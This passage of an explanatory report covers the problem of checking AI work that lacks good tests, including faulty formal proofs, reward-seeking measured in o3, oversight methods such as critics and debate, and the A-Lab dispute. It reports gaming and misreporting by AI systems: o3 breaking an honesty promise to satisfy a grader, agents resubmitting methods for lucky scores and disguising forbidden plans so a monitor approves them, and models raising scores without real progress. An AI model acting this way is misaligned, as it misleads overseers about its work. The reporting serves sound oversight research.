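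Maintainers also miss things. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents wrote to try to make software faster. Only one in nine included a test of the performance it was meant to improve. In most of the accepted changes that came with tests, those tests also passed on the old code, so they gave no evidence that the change had worked.

Some of the maintainers' standards can become automatic checks. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the company Cognition. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, writing down what would make them accept a change. One of the resulting checks runs the AI's own tests on the original faulty code and requires them to fail. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

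In one task, the AI had to send every warning message through a single new function. Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of each long warning through it and printed the other lines directly. The program's output was identical, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The maintainers wanted code that would still work after such a change, and had to write a separate criterion to check for this.

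### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker doesn't have the gaps that software tests have, but it verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

A small error in translating a statement into Lean can change whether it is true. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. A careless translation of "a − b + b = a" using natural numbers is therefore false, since 2 − 3 + 3 = 3. The same mistake makes "a − b is never negative" true for every a and b, although it is false for ordinary integers. Even a very good model would fail to prove the first statement, while proving the second takes no skill.

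A statement can also be **vacuous**, meaning that its conditions can never all hold. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7" is true because no such primes exist. Lean will accept a proof of it, and would also accept a proof that all such primes are divisible by 11.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such faults in five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants. Their programs flagged 4,833 possible faults, of which they could prove 398 mechanically. These figures don't give an error rate, because many variants contain the same problems and a single problem can trigger several warnings. Also, more than half of the proven faults were in one benchmark, ProverBench.

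The faults lowered some scores and raised others. The researchers corrected 20 problems that had proven faults and that neither of two AI provers had solved. One prover then solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, correcting statements that were weaker than intended lowered the provers' scores. The overall score could therefore look about right even when many individual results were wrong.

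Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe an AI system, Aristotle, that solved a formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 in a public collection. The formal version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Aristotle had correctly proved the statement it was given. In a different kind of failure, at least three proofs from DeepSeek's prover relied on a bug, since fixed by Lean's developers, that made Lean report success without a full kernel check.

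Comparing the formal statement with the original can miss errors. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of certain functions that passed this comparison after being translated back into ordinary mathematics. A later review of the proof found that two of the statement's conditions contradicted each other. The project now tests for this automatically by replacing the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and running the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the conditions are contradictory.

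Published mathematics can introduce errors into a formal proof too. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) reports a Lean proof in geometry that initially assumed some results from the literature. If one of those had been false as written in Lean, the main theorems could have been vacuous. The mathematicians had GPT-6 Astra spend several hours trying to exploit the assumptions, and it found wrong claims in two of the sources. They then replaced the assumptions one by one with formal proofs.

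Proof checking is still useful despite these problems. With the Riemann hypothesis, people had to vet only a short formal statement, not the proof. The risk is greater when an AI writes thousands of formal statements as well as the proofs, and nobody reads either.

### Training that teaches a model to seek scores

Training on scores could change what a model is trying to do. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Its behavior is the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

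*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model follows its grader or its developers' wishes. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour. A model that acts only on its developers' wishes should do what the leadership prefers in both cases, whereas a **reward-seeking** model should do what the grader rewards. The researchers did not use the simpler method of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might not believe it or might recognise a test.

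They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could finish the job only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing | Grader believed to reward honesty |
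|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the model's belief about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version could keep its promise, and nearly always did when it believed honesty would score well. Without any invented documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the 87% case.

The same trend appeared, on average, in 14 coding tests where the conflict was over something harmless, such as quotation mark style. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, such as users and developers, the model's choices changed little over training. That makes it less likely that the late version had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind. The strength of the trend varied between tests, though, and OpenAI didn't release these versions of o3, so the percentages don't describe a model that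 people use.

Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to increase with more training, because working out what the grader rewards helps on almost every task. This would matter most for work that has no good check. A model that has learned to satisfy graders has no clear incentive to do such work well, and a human grader with limited time gives it an incentive to produce work that looks right.

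Developers can usually correct a bad habit by adding training tasks in which the habit lowers the score. That may not work for reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the new tasks reward will score as well as one that shares the developers' aims. A reward-seeking model can also pass tests meant to detect reward-seeking. In one hand-picked example, a model decided to side with users over the grader, saying that graders would reward it for doing so.

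## The case that hard-to-check work can be made checkable

If training makes a model better at satisfying its grader, one response is to build a better grader. On this third view, whether a task has a good check depends partly on how much effort people have put into making one.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Jan Leike argues that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields. People can tell which smartphone they prefer without being able to build one, and spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in. He accepts some exceptions, such as signatures, where signing your name is easier than working out whether a given scribble is yours. But he thinks research, including AI alignment research, follows the general rule.

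Wentworth would reply that the phone's owner misses most of its flaws, but Leike's claim is mainly about what people can evaluate with help. A programmer who would never have found a bug can often confirm it once somebody shows her the line of code and an input that makes it fail. Supporters of the third view have proposed several ways to provide such help.

### Preparing the check in advance

Wei points out that preparation, such as writing an answer key for mathematics problems or a test suite for code, can make later checks easy.

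Preparing a check is more worthwhile the more often people will use it. Suppose writing a test suite takes 100 hours, and reviewing one attempt by hand takes 20 minutes. Reviewing 10,000 attempts by hand would take more than 3,300 hours, so the tests would save a great deal of work. For a single attempt, people would spend 100 hours writing tests to save 20 minutes of review. Preparation therefore suits training, where a model attempts the same problem many times, better than a one-off decision, such as whether to buy a particular competitor.

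Experts can also create something like an answer key for judging research proposals. For TASTE, the test of research judgement described at the start, Baig and colleagues had ten safety researchers rate 135 AI-written proposals, with four researchers rating each one. The rating and discussion sessions took about 90 researcher-hours and yielded 92 usable pairs of proposals after filtering, or roughly one pair per hour. Anyone with access to the pairs can now score a new model without asking the experts again, but the key covers only those 92 pairs.

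### Splitting the work into parts

Another method is decomposition, dividing a piece of work until a person or a program can check each part. Someone lists the claims that must all be true for the work to be good, and splits any claim that is still too hard to check. After the checks, someone has to confirm that the claims together show the whole work is good. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis this way, by confirming four separate conditions.

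Research results can be checked in a similar way, without requiring an opinion on whether the research is good. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent ways to make other models behave better. Before each experiment, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change once it saw the results. One monitoring model read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way. A separate program then measured whether the trained model had improved.

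Decomposition can miss errors if the list of parts is incomplete. For example, a method for making models honest could pass every check on its code and data even though the honesty test measures something other than honesty. Small errors also accumulate. If an argument has 50 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right after checking, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99^50, or about 61%.

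Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, doubt that decomposition and similar methods will be enough for alignment research. They worry that some important parts of the research are fuzzy and hard to supervise, so the results could look compelling but contain critical errors that neither people nor AI agents spot. Developers would then build the next system in the false belief that they knew how to make it safe. The paper sets aside the possibility that an AI sabotages the work, and also the possibility that nobody finds a solution, since people would at least know about that failure.

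### Critics and debaters

When one model writes an answer, a second model can also help a person judge it by listing possible flaws and where to find them. The person then checks each one. This assumes that the critic finds the flaws that matter and that the person can recognise a real flaw. A critic that raises 200 false alarms may be no more useful than one that finds nothing.

It is hard to tell whether such help works on tasks that people can't evaluate, because nobody knows the right verdicts. Leike recommends a randomised trial with planted flaws:

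1. Take a real request and a model's answer to it.
2. Make a second version of the answer with a subtle flaw added.
3. Show each evaluator one version, chosen at random, with or without help from an AI critic.
4. Count how often the evaluators find the planted flaw.

The experimenters know which answers are worse because they made them worse. Chadwick used the same idea when he blocked the particles in Pettersson's laboratory without telling the assistants. In the experiment Leike describes, people found more flaws in summaries when they had model-written critiques, whether the summary came from an AI, a person, or a person who had added a flaw on purpose. He called the effect fairly subtle at that stage. An audience member objected that evaluators might notice signs of tampering rather than the flaw, and Leike agreed that such clues could be hard to remove.

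He would like to repeat the process in levels. People can judge level-one tasks without help. To judge level-two tasks, they need an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, and to judge level-three tasks, they need an assistant from level two. For example, a critic might be able to demonstrate a bug only with a complicated test, and a person might then need a second critic to look for mistakes in the test.

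The weak point of this approach is that overseers have to know when to trust the assistant. Leike worries that a model may be better than its overseers at telling which level a task belongs to. If it can recognise a task that they can't evaluate, it could do anything on that task. A reward-seeking model would have good reason to learn which tasks its overseers can evaluate and which they can't.

In a **debate**, two models defend opposite answers in front of a judge. If the question is whether a 300-page report supports its conclusion, one model might point to a table on page 212 that contradicts the summary, and the other might reply that the table covers a different year. The judge can then settle the dispute by reading one page. This method relies on the argument narrowing to a point the judge can decide, and on false answers being harder to defend than true ones. Someone at Leike's talk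 had used a version of it with physicists. He couldn't follow what they told him about quantum gravity, but he had learned to get two of them to argue with each other.

Baig and colleagues' data provide some evidence on how discussion affects human experts. They compared each researcher's preferences, before and after the paired discussions, with those of the other pair who had rated the same proposals. Among judgements that researchers held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68% after the discussions, but among all judgements it fell from 53% to 49%. Discussion therefore did not generally bring researchers closer to other experts' views, although it may have helped them recognise which of their own opinions were solid. The researchers were colleagues sharing views rather than advocates trained to win, so the result is only loosely relevant to debates between models. When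 experts disagree about whether a technique would work, an argument can show which experiment would settle the question, but somebody still has to run the experiment.

### Writing down the standard

A **rubric** is a written list of what good work must have. Experts write the criteria, a person or a model scores the work against each one, and somebody combines the scores. The maintainers who wrote acceptance criteria for Cognition's coding tasks were building rubrics. The method assumes experts can put their standards into words, and that the judge will apply those words as the experts meant them.

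The second assumption caused trouble in TASTE. Researchers used a rubric to score each proposal's idea, approach and overall quality from 1 to 5. An overall score of 1 meant typical language model output, and a 5 meant a proposal worthy of a full-time safety researcher. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Researchers were instructed not to dwell on how well the proposal answered its question, because a dull proposal can answer a question perfectly.

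Most models judged better with the rubric than with no guidance. But when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations still relied on which one answered it better. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs of this kind, or about three more correct answers. Model judges also make other systematic errors, which do more harm once the judges' scores are used in training.

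Some models got better when given examples of researchers' preferences, but their explanations often used crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. Such rules could raise a model's score on this test without improving its judgement of research.

### Waiting for a measurable effect

Work that can't be measured directly may have effects that can be measured later. For research, one such effect is how often other people cite it. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes ranking papers by *citation velocity*, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to a paper's total citations at regular intervals. A paper with 10, 20, 31 and 41 citations at six-month intervals has a citation velocity of a little over 10 citations per six months.

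Computing the slope takes no expertise, and old papers provide thousands of cases with no waiting. But the method relies on citations reflecting how much a paper helped the field. Papers on fashionable subjects collect citations quickly, and a flawed paper can too if many others cite it to correct its mistake.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them in four research areas, and compared these with the papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This comparison measures how well a model anticipates a field, so an excellent proposal that nobody else thought of would score poorly. The score would therefore be risky to use as the only reward in training.

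*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures a more direct effect, the amount of computing a researcher needs to reach a given result. If an expert needs 40 GPU-hours of experiments to reach some score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The model only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the implementation, so that judgement could be measured separately from programming skill. The study used eight open-ended tasks in AI development and 24 human experts, and the baseline for each task was the best expert attempt. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of an average expert run.

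So at least one kind of research judgement is measurable, and AI is already better at it than these experts were. However, TasteVal's tasks came with the research problem already chosen, so they don't test the ability to pick interesting problems, which Sherburn counts as part of research taste.

### Predicting experiments instead of running them

Some research has a good check that costs too much to use in training. For example, an AI could learn to propose better ways of training language models if each proposal were scored by training a model that way and measuring how well it does. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that testing 25,600 proposals, at about 45 GPU-hours each, would take 1,152,000 GPU-hours and cost over $16 million.

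They replaced most of the experiments with predictions from a **research world model**, a model that predicts how an experiment would turn out. They used GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, without training it further. They gave it the records of 100 real experiments and had it estimate the gain from each new proposal. Those estimates became the reward for training a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, to write proposals. Three times during training, they ran real experiments on proposals that GPT-6 Sol had rated highly and added the results to its records.

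The finished system needed 200 real experiments. The researchers then tested its proposals with real runs on training tasks it had not seen. On conventional language models, its average gain was more than twice that of GPT-6 Sol, even when GPT-6 Sol could consult 300 experimental records. The share of its proposals that made the target model worse fell from 70% before training to 39% after.

The same study also included a version without the extra experiments, in which the predictor kept its original 100 records throughout. Its accuracy at predicting which of two proposals would do better fell from 72% early in training to 37% by the end, which is worse than chance. The predictor that kept receiving new results was still right 61% of the time.

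The predictor had stayed the same while the proposals changed. It wrongly expected that one harmful change to the training procedure of a small model called NanoChat would help. Training therefore rewarded proposals that included this change, and their share of the NanoChat proposals rose from 30% to 79% by the middle of the run. In the other version, the first round of real experiments exposed the error, and the share fell to 8%.

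Testing the highest-rated proposals worked better than testing random ones. With the same number of real experiments, it led to an average gain of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text), compared with 10.8 for random selection. Spot checks are most useful for proposals that the predictor overrates, because training is about to reinforce them. An overseer who samples an AI's work at random, as the payroll clerk sampled payslips, could miss these cases.

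Predictors also need to be trained on failures. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a machine-learning program will print, including whether it will crash. The model's training data includes failed runs, because a predictor trained only on successful runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where people need it most. The founders of Periodic Labs similarly complained that published papers include too few failures to learn from.

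It is less clear how well such predictions carry over to new settings. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected over 2,600 experimental records from nine research environments, representing more than 171,000 GPU-hours, and used the predictions to choose which experiments to run when only a limited number were possible. Knowledge from earlier experiments in the same environment raised the best gain by 15.8%, and knowledge from other environments raised it by 11.6%. That is encouraging, but all nine environments involved training or running language models. Predictions also have to be based on real results and repeatedly checked against them, so they help much less with work that nobody can safely test.

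### AI agents on ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues' study is the best evidence so far of what happens when people have already built good measurements. Researchers have published benchmarks even for deception, which sounds like a matter of judgement. These benchmarks test a narrower version, in which a model under pressure states something it otherwise treats as false. Similar benchmarks exist for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), invented facts and seven other failures in the study.

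For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and spent about 30 minutes training a small open model on one GPU. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The score for each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

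share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. If a method closes 90%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by doing very well on two benchmarks and ignoring the third. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

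For each of the ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly held up on models up to 4.7 times larger and in Petri, an automated audit in which one model probes another over several turns of conversation. The variety of benchmarks mattered, because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

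Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, after 6.4 hours of work on average. The comparison favours the agents, because people could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so includes some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the test of general abilities, so there was little to beat. The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that people build the benchmarks and then refine the promising methods that agents find.

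In another experiment, the agents did about equally well in the 30 runs they began from a human idea and the 30 they began from a direction of their own. One explanation is that quick checks reduce the need for good judgement at the start. An agent that can test 150 methods in two days loses little by starting with a poor one, so judging proposals well matters much more for a research group whose experiments are so expensive that it can run only two a year.

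Monitors found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score through random variation, as the models in Epoch AI's experiment had. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing model would approve it. None of the detected attempts became a reported result, but the researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

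Chen and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 produced about 2,400 training examples that brought the early version to 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is a striking result for so few examples, but the audit measured only the ten chosen failures.

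The preparation required limits this approach. If a failure is new, or so rare that nobody has built a test for it, the agents have no score to improve. Some failures may also appear only after an AI has worked for days, so each attempt would take far longer than 30 minutes.

### How well models judge proposals

TASTE covers a part of research for which no such measurements exist. Models were shown two proposals and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human experts. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 only just did better than chance, and the other models' results were indistinguishable from chance.

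Fable 5 showed some signs of ability. It scored 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the most, and it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people. But when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

A commenter on Baig and colleagues' post objected that the researchers and the models both had too little to work with. The commenter estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and said that the models wrote little and could not search the web. This is a fair criticism of both the 77% and the 60%, since experts with a day for each proposal might agree more often or change their minds.

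Since the labels are only opinions, a low score could also mean that a model's taste is different rather than worse. But Baig and colleagues found one fault that doesn't depend on the labels. When they swapped the order of two proposals, models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The order can't affect which proposal is better, so the models failed what amounts to a metamorphic test. Models that were more sensitive to the order also tended to score lower on the benchmark.

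### Does skill carry over?

If practice on checkable tasks also improved performance on uncheckable ones, developers could improve a model's research judgement by training it on mathematics and code, without having to measure that judgement.

Skills carry over between fairly similar tasks. When Lin and colleagues left a family of models out of training, their system's proposals for that family still brought more than twice the gain that GPT-6 Sol's proposals did. Chen and colleagues' methods worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen. But in both cases, the new task resembled the old one, and its results could also be measured.

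The evidence is weaker for tasks without a good check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance on TASTE, though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents when Baig and colleagues ran it. The contrast with TasteVal is also suggestive, since the best model on TasteVal designed experiments more efficiently than experts, while most models on TASTE could not tell which proposals experts preferred. The two tests used different models and different kinds of question, so the difference in results may have other causes.

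Ordinary office work shows a similar pattern. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) had the impression that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He also thought it was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly.

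Practice on checkable tasks may still improve a model's open-ended work. A model can fall short of an employee's standard and still be much better than its predecessor, and in their earlier exercise at Epoch, Hong and colleagues found that the best models averaged 65% on work with no automatic check. The studies also compare finished models that differ in size, data and training, so they can't isolate the effect of practice on checkable tasks. A cleaner experiment would take two copies of one model, give only one of them extra practice on mathematics and code, and have experts compare their open-ended work without knowing which copy produced it. The experts' verdicts would have to be reliable enough to detect a difference, and the 53% agreement at which Baig and colleagues' researchers started would be too low.

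## What a physical measurement settles and what it leaves open

Experts who compare research proposals often disagree, but people who read the same balance rarely do. Laboratories run by AI are a good test of whether ending in a measurement is enough to make AI work easy to oversee, since nearly all their work ends in one. So far, people have seldom disputed the readings, but they have argued for years about what some of them show.

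### A reading that the AI does not write

A model that makes a mistake may repeat it when it checks its own work. Ding and colleagues' survey gives the example of ChemCrow, an early AI assistant for chemists. Its developers tried using the language model GPT-4 to evaluate results, but according to the survey, GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls an AI system's success verifiable only if people can check it with evidence other than the model's own account. It recommends comparing the state of the world with what the user asked for, rather than asking the model whether it succeeded.

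A balance weighing a cup of water shows the same number whether the AI's report is confident, hesitant or beautifully written. Good prose might sway a reviewer, but it can't change the reading as long as the AI can't interfere with the balance. This advantage applies only to the number, and a person or program still has to work out what it means.

### Forty-one powders

A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that in 17 days A-Lab made 41 new compounds out of the 58 it attempted (71%). The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures, and calculations predicted that all of them would be stable or nearly so.

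For each target, the laboratory ran the same loop:

1. Models trained on published recipes proposed starting powders and a temperature.
2. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and ground up the product.
3. An instrument measured the product by X-ray diffraction.
4. Software worked out which compounds the product contained, and how much of each.
5. If the target made up no more than half of the product, another program could suggest a new recipe. Otherwise the laboratory moved on.

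A false positive in step 4 would therefore end the search for a recipe that worked.

X-ray diffraction works because the atoms in a crystal sit in a repeating pattern. X-rays that bounce off the atoms reinforce one another at certain angles, so the detector records a row of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. To identify a compound, chemists calculate the peaks that a proposed structure would produce and adjust its details until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as well as possible. They call this Rietveld refinement. A-Lab used votes from 100 random variants of a neural network to predict which compounds were present. It then used a second program, trained by reinforcement learning to reduce the mismatch between the patterns, to do the refinement.

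Each of A-Lab's scans took eight minutes, but different structures can produce nearly identical patterns, so a good fit doesn't prove that the proposed structure is right. Because the compounds were new, A-Lab also had no reference sample to break the experimenter's regress, as a known weight does for a kitchen scale. It had to compare its measurements with patterns simulated from the predicted structures.

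### What the critics found

Soon after the paper appeared, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, said publicly that it had very serious problems. He then worked with Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton. Their full analysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), covered 43 compounds, the original 41 and two more that the Berkeley team had made by regrinding and reheating failed samples by hand. In seven of these, the target made up less than half of the product. The critics found at least one problem with 35 of the other 36.

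| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the data very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing in the data supports the predicted arrangement of atoms | 24 |
| Other chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

The most common problem concerns whether a crystal's atoms are arranged in an ordered way. Suppose potassium atoms replace some of the sodium atoms in table salt. The potassium can sit in random sodium positions, which makes the crystal disordered, or follow a repeating pattern, which makes it ordered. Random arrangements are hard to compute, so the Materials Project contains only ordered structures. A compound that chemists know in its disordered form can therefore appear in the database as a new, ordered one.

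Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that needed manual help, shows how the critics reasoned. The predicted structure has magnesium and nickel atoms in a repeating arrangement, which should produce an extra peak at about 21.1 degrees in the diffraction pattern. The measured pattern has no such peak and fits a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years.

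The critics also estimated the proportions of the two metals in the mixture. The repeating unit of magnesium oxide is 4.214 ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), and that of nickel oxide is 4.172. A mixture with three parts magnesium to one part nickel should have a unit about 4.203 ångströms wide, a quarter of the way from the first figure to the second, and the sample's unit was that wide. So the sample contained the right metals in the right proportions, but not in the predicted arrangement.

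In other cases, the measurement could not have settled the question. The predicted form of one copper compound differs from the known form mainly by a diffraction peak at 9.3 degrees, which A-Lab's scans missed because they started at 10. For another compound, the prediction depended on how tin and antimony atoms were arranged. X-rays scatter off electrons, and the two elements have almost the same number, so they are hard to distinguish by X-ray diffraction.

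Leeman and colleagues thought the more basic mistake was to look only for evidence that the target was present. If known compounds explain the pattern just as well, it isn't evidence that the robot made a new one. They accepted that A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets (5%) as predicted, but concluded that it had discovered no new materials, because other chemists had reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

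Their analysis was limited too, because they had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they did not claim that their own fits were definitive. They also praised much of the work, including the robotics and the choice of recipes.

According to Chemistry World (2024), Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the A-Lab team, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the team had aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, said that for now a knowledgeable person has to work out what such a laboratory has made.

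### The correction

In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that they had re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand. They removed one compound because it had been in the system's training data by mistake. Of the 40 remaining successes, they confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. They also explained that they had called the compounds novel because these were new to A-Lab's system, though possibly not to other chemists.

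The article by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, with "inorganic" replacing "novel", and reports a success rate of 63%, or 36 of 57 targets. The team also ran a stricter test that the critics had demanded, looking for known compounds that could explain the peaks instead of the target. For each of the 36, they found a satisfactory fit only when they included the target. Outside reviewers assessed this re-analysis. Many samples still contained prominent by-products, so confirming that a sample contains the target doesn't show that it is pure.

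The critics may still have been right about most of the compounds. The corrected article counts a target as made if the product is an ordered or partly disordered version of it. Leeman and colleagues reject that standard because disorder can change a material's magnetic and electrical properties. A disordered powder with the right composition and basic structure is a success under the team's definition, but under the critics' it is a known material that the laboratory failed to recognise. A chemist who needs the magnetic behaviour of the ordered version should use the critics' definition, while one who wants to know whether the recipes produce roughly the intended compound could reasonably use the team's.

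Both sides used the same diffraction measurements but disagreed about how to fit them, which alternatives to consider and what to count as the target. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who argues that experimental results provide a reward that is hard to hack, co-wrote the A-Lab paper. The dispute shows that a laboratory can wrongly conclude from genuine measurements that it succeeded. It doesn't refute his argument, since nobody accused the software of tampering with a powder or an instrument.

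The case also shows that analysis can be the slow part of checking. The robots ran about 21 experiments a day, but more than two years passed between the paper and its correction. Leeman and colleagues warn that if people have to do the analysis, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one.

### A score can rise while the experiment does not improve

At A-Lab, people discovered the gap between the software's verdict and the facts only afterwards. A group in China designed an experiment to measure such a gap as it arises. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, had language models run optical experiments step by step, choosing at each step what to measure or adjust next. They kept three quantities apart:

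- The **visible score** summarises how well the experiment seems to be going. The model always sees it.
- The **residuals** are separate measures of how far the experiment departs from particular physical conditions. Some models saw them and others did not.
- The **withheld reference** is the true answer, such as the actual shape of an object. The models never saw it, and the researchers used it to judge whether a step had brought real progress.

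One task was to measure an object's shape by projecting patterns of light onto it and photographing the result. The score could rise because the reconstruction covered more of the surface, even if the added depth measurements were invalid. The residuals included a measure of unusable depth readings, which would reveal the problem. In another task, the model shaped a laser beam into a target pattern. The score could improve even as light spread outside the intended area.

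The researchers counted how often a step raised the score by more than measurement error without any matching improvement against the reference. They also varied the instructions, asking some models to choose the next valid step and others to prioritize raising the score immediately.

| Instruction | Model sees only the score | Model also sees the residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next valid step | 23.6% | 0.9% |
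| Raise the score now | 39.0% | 1.9% |

All 7,486 of these valid decisions, across 90 problems, took place in simulators. The withheld reference was easy to obtain because the researchers had created the object and knew its exact shape. But a simulator contains only the faults its makers thought to include. The percentages also depend on how much the score leaves out, so another laboratory's score could mislead a model more or less often.

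The comparison is still good evidence that the kind of feedback matters. When the researchers combined all the residuals into one number, the rate of false progress was 11.6%, compared with 39.5% for the score alone and 2.3% for the full set of residuals. This is probably because a single total lets an improvement in one condition hide a problem in another.

The models benefited from the information in the residuals, not just from having more numbers to look at. On a separate set of 270 problems, one group received dummy residuals that resembled the real ones but had nothing to do with the experiment. Models with real residuals reached the target and stayed there in 75.8% of cases, compared with between 33.9% and 60.1% for the dummy group and three other comparison methods.

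A fixed rule that chose steps from the same residuals used almost as little of the experimental budget as the language model, with an overall difference of 0.9% of the full budget, so most of the benefit did not come from the model. The model did better than the rule when conditions changed and slightly worse when they were familiar.

The researchers then moved selected procedures to real instruments without letting the models revise them. They checked the shape measurements against a separate laser instrument. In the main set-up, the transferred procedure used 60.0% of the available projections on average, compared with 95.8% for a standard method. In beam shaping, the spots of light were 0.67 units wide on the real equipment, compared with 0.59 in the simulator and a target of 0.50. These tests show that the procedures work outside a simulator, though beam shaping lost some accuracy. They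 don't show how often a model would mistake a higher score for progress while running a real instrument.

### Checking each step

A final measurement can also show that an experiment failed without showing where. Small risks add up over a long procedure. If 20 independent steps each work 99% of the time, all of them succeed in only about 82% of runs. In the other 18%, the final measurement may reveal a failure, but any of the 20 steps could be responsible. If a gel conducts electricity poorly, perhaps the robot added too little of the conductive ingredient, the hot plate was too cool, or a cable was loose.

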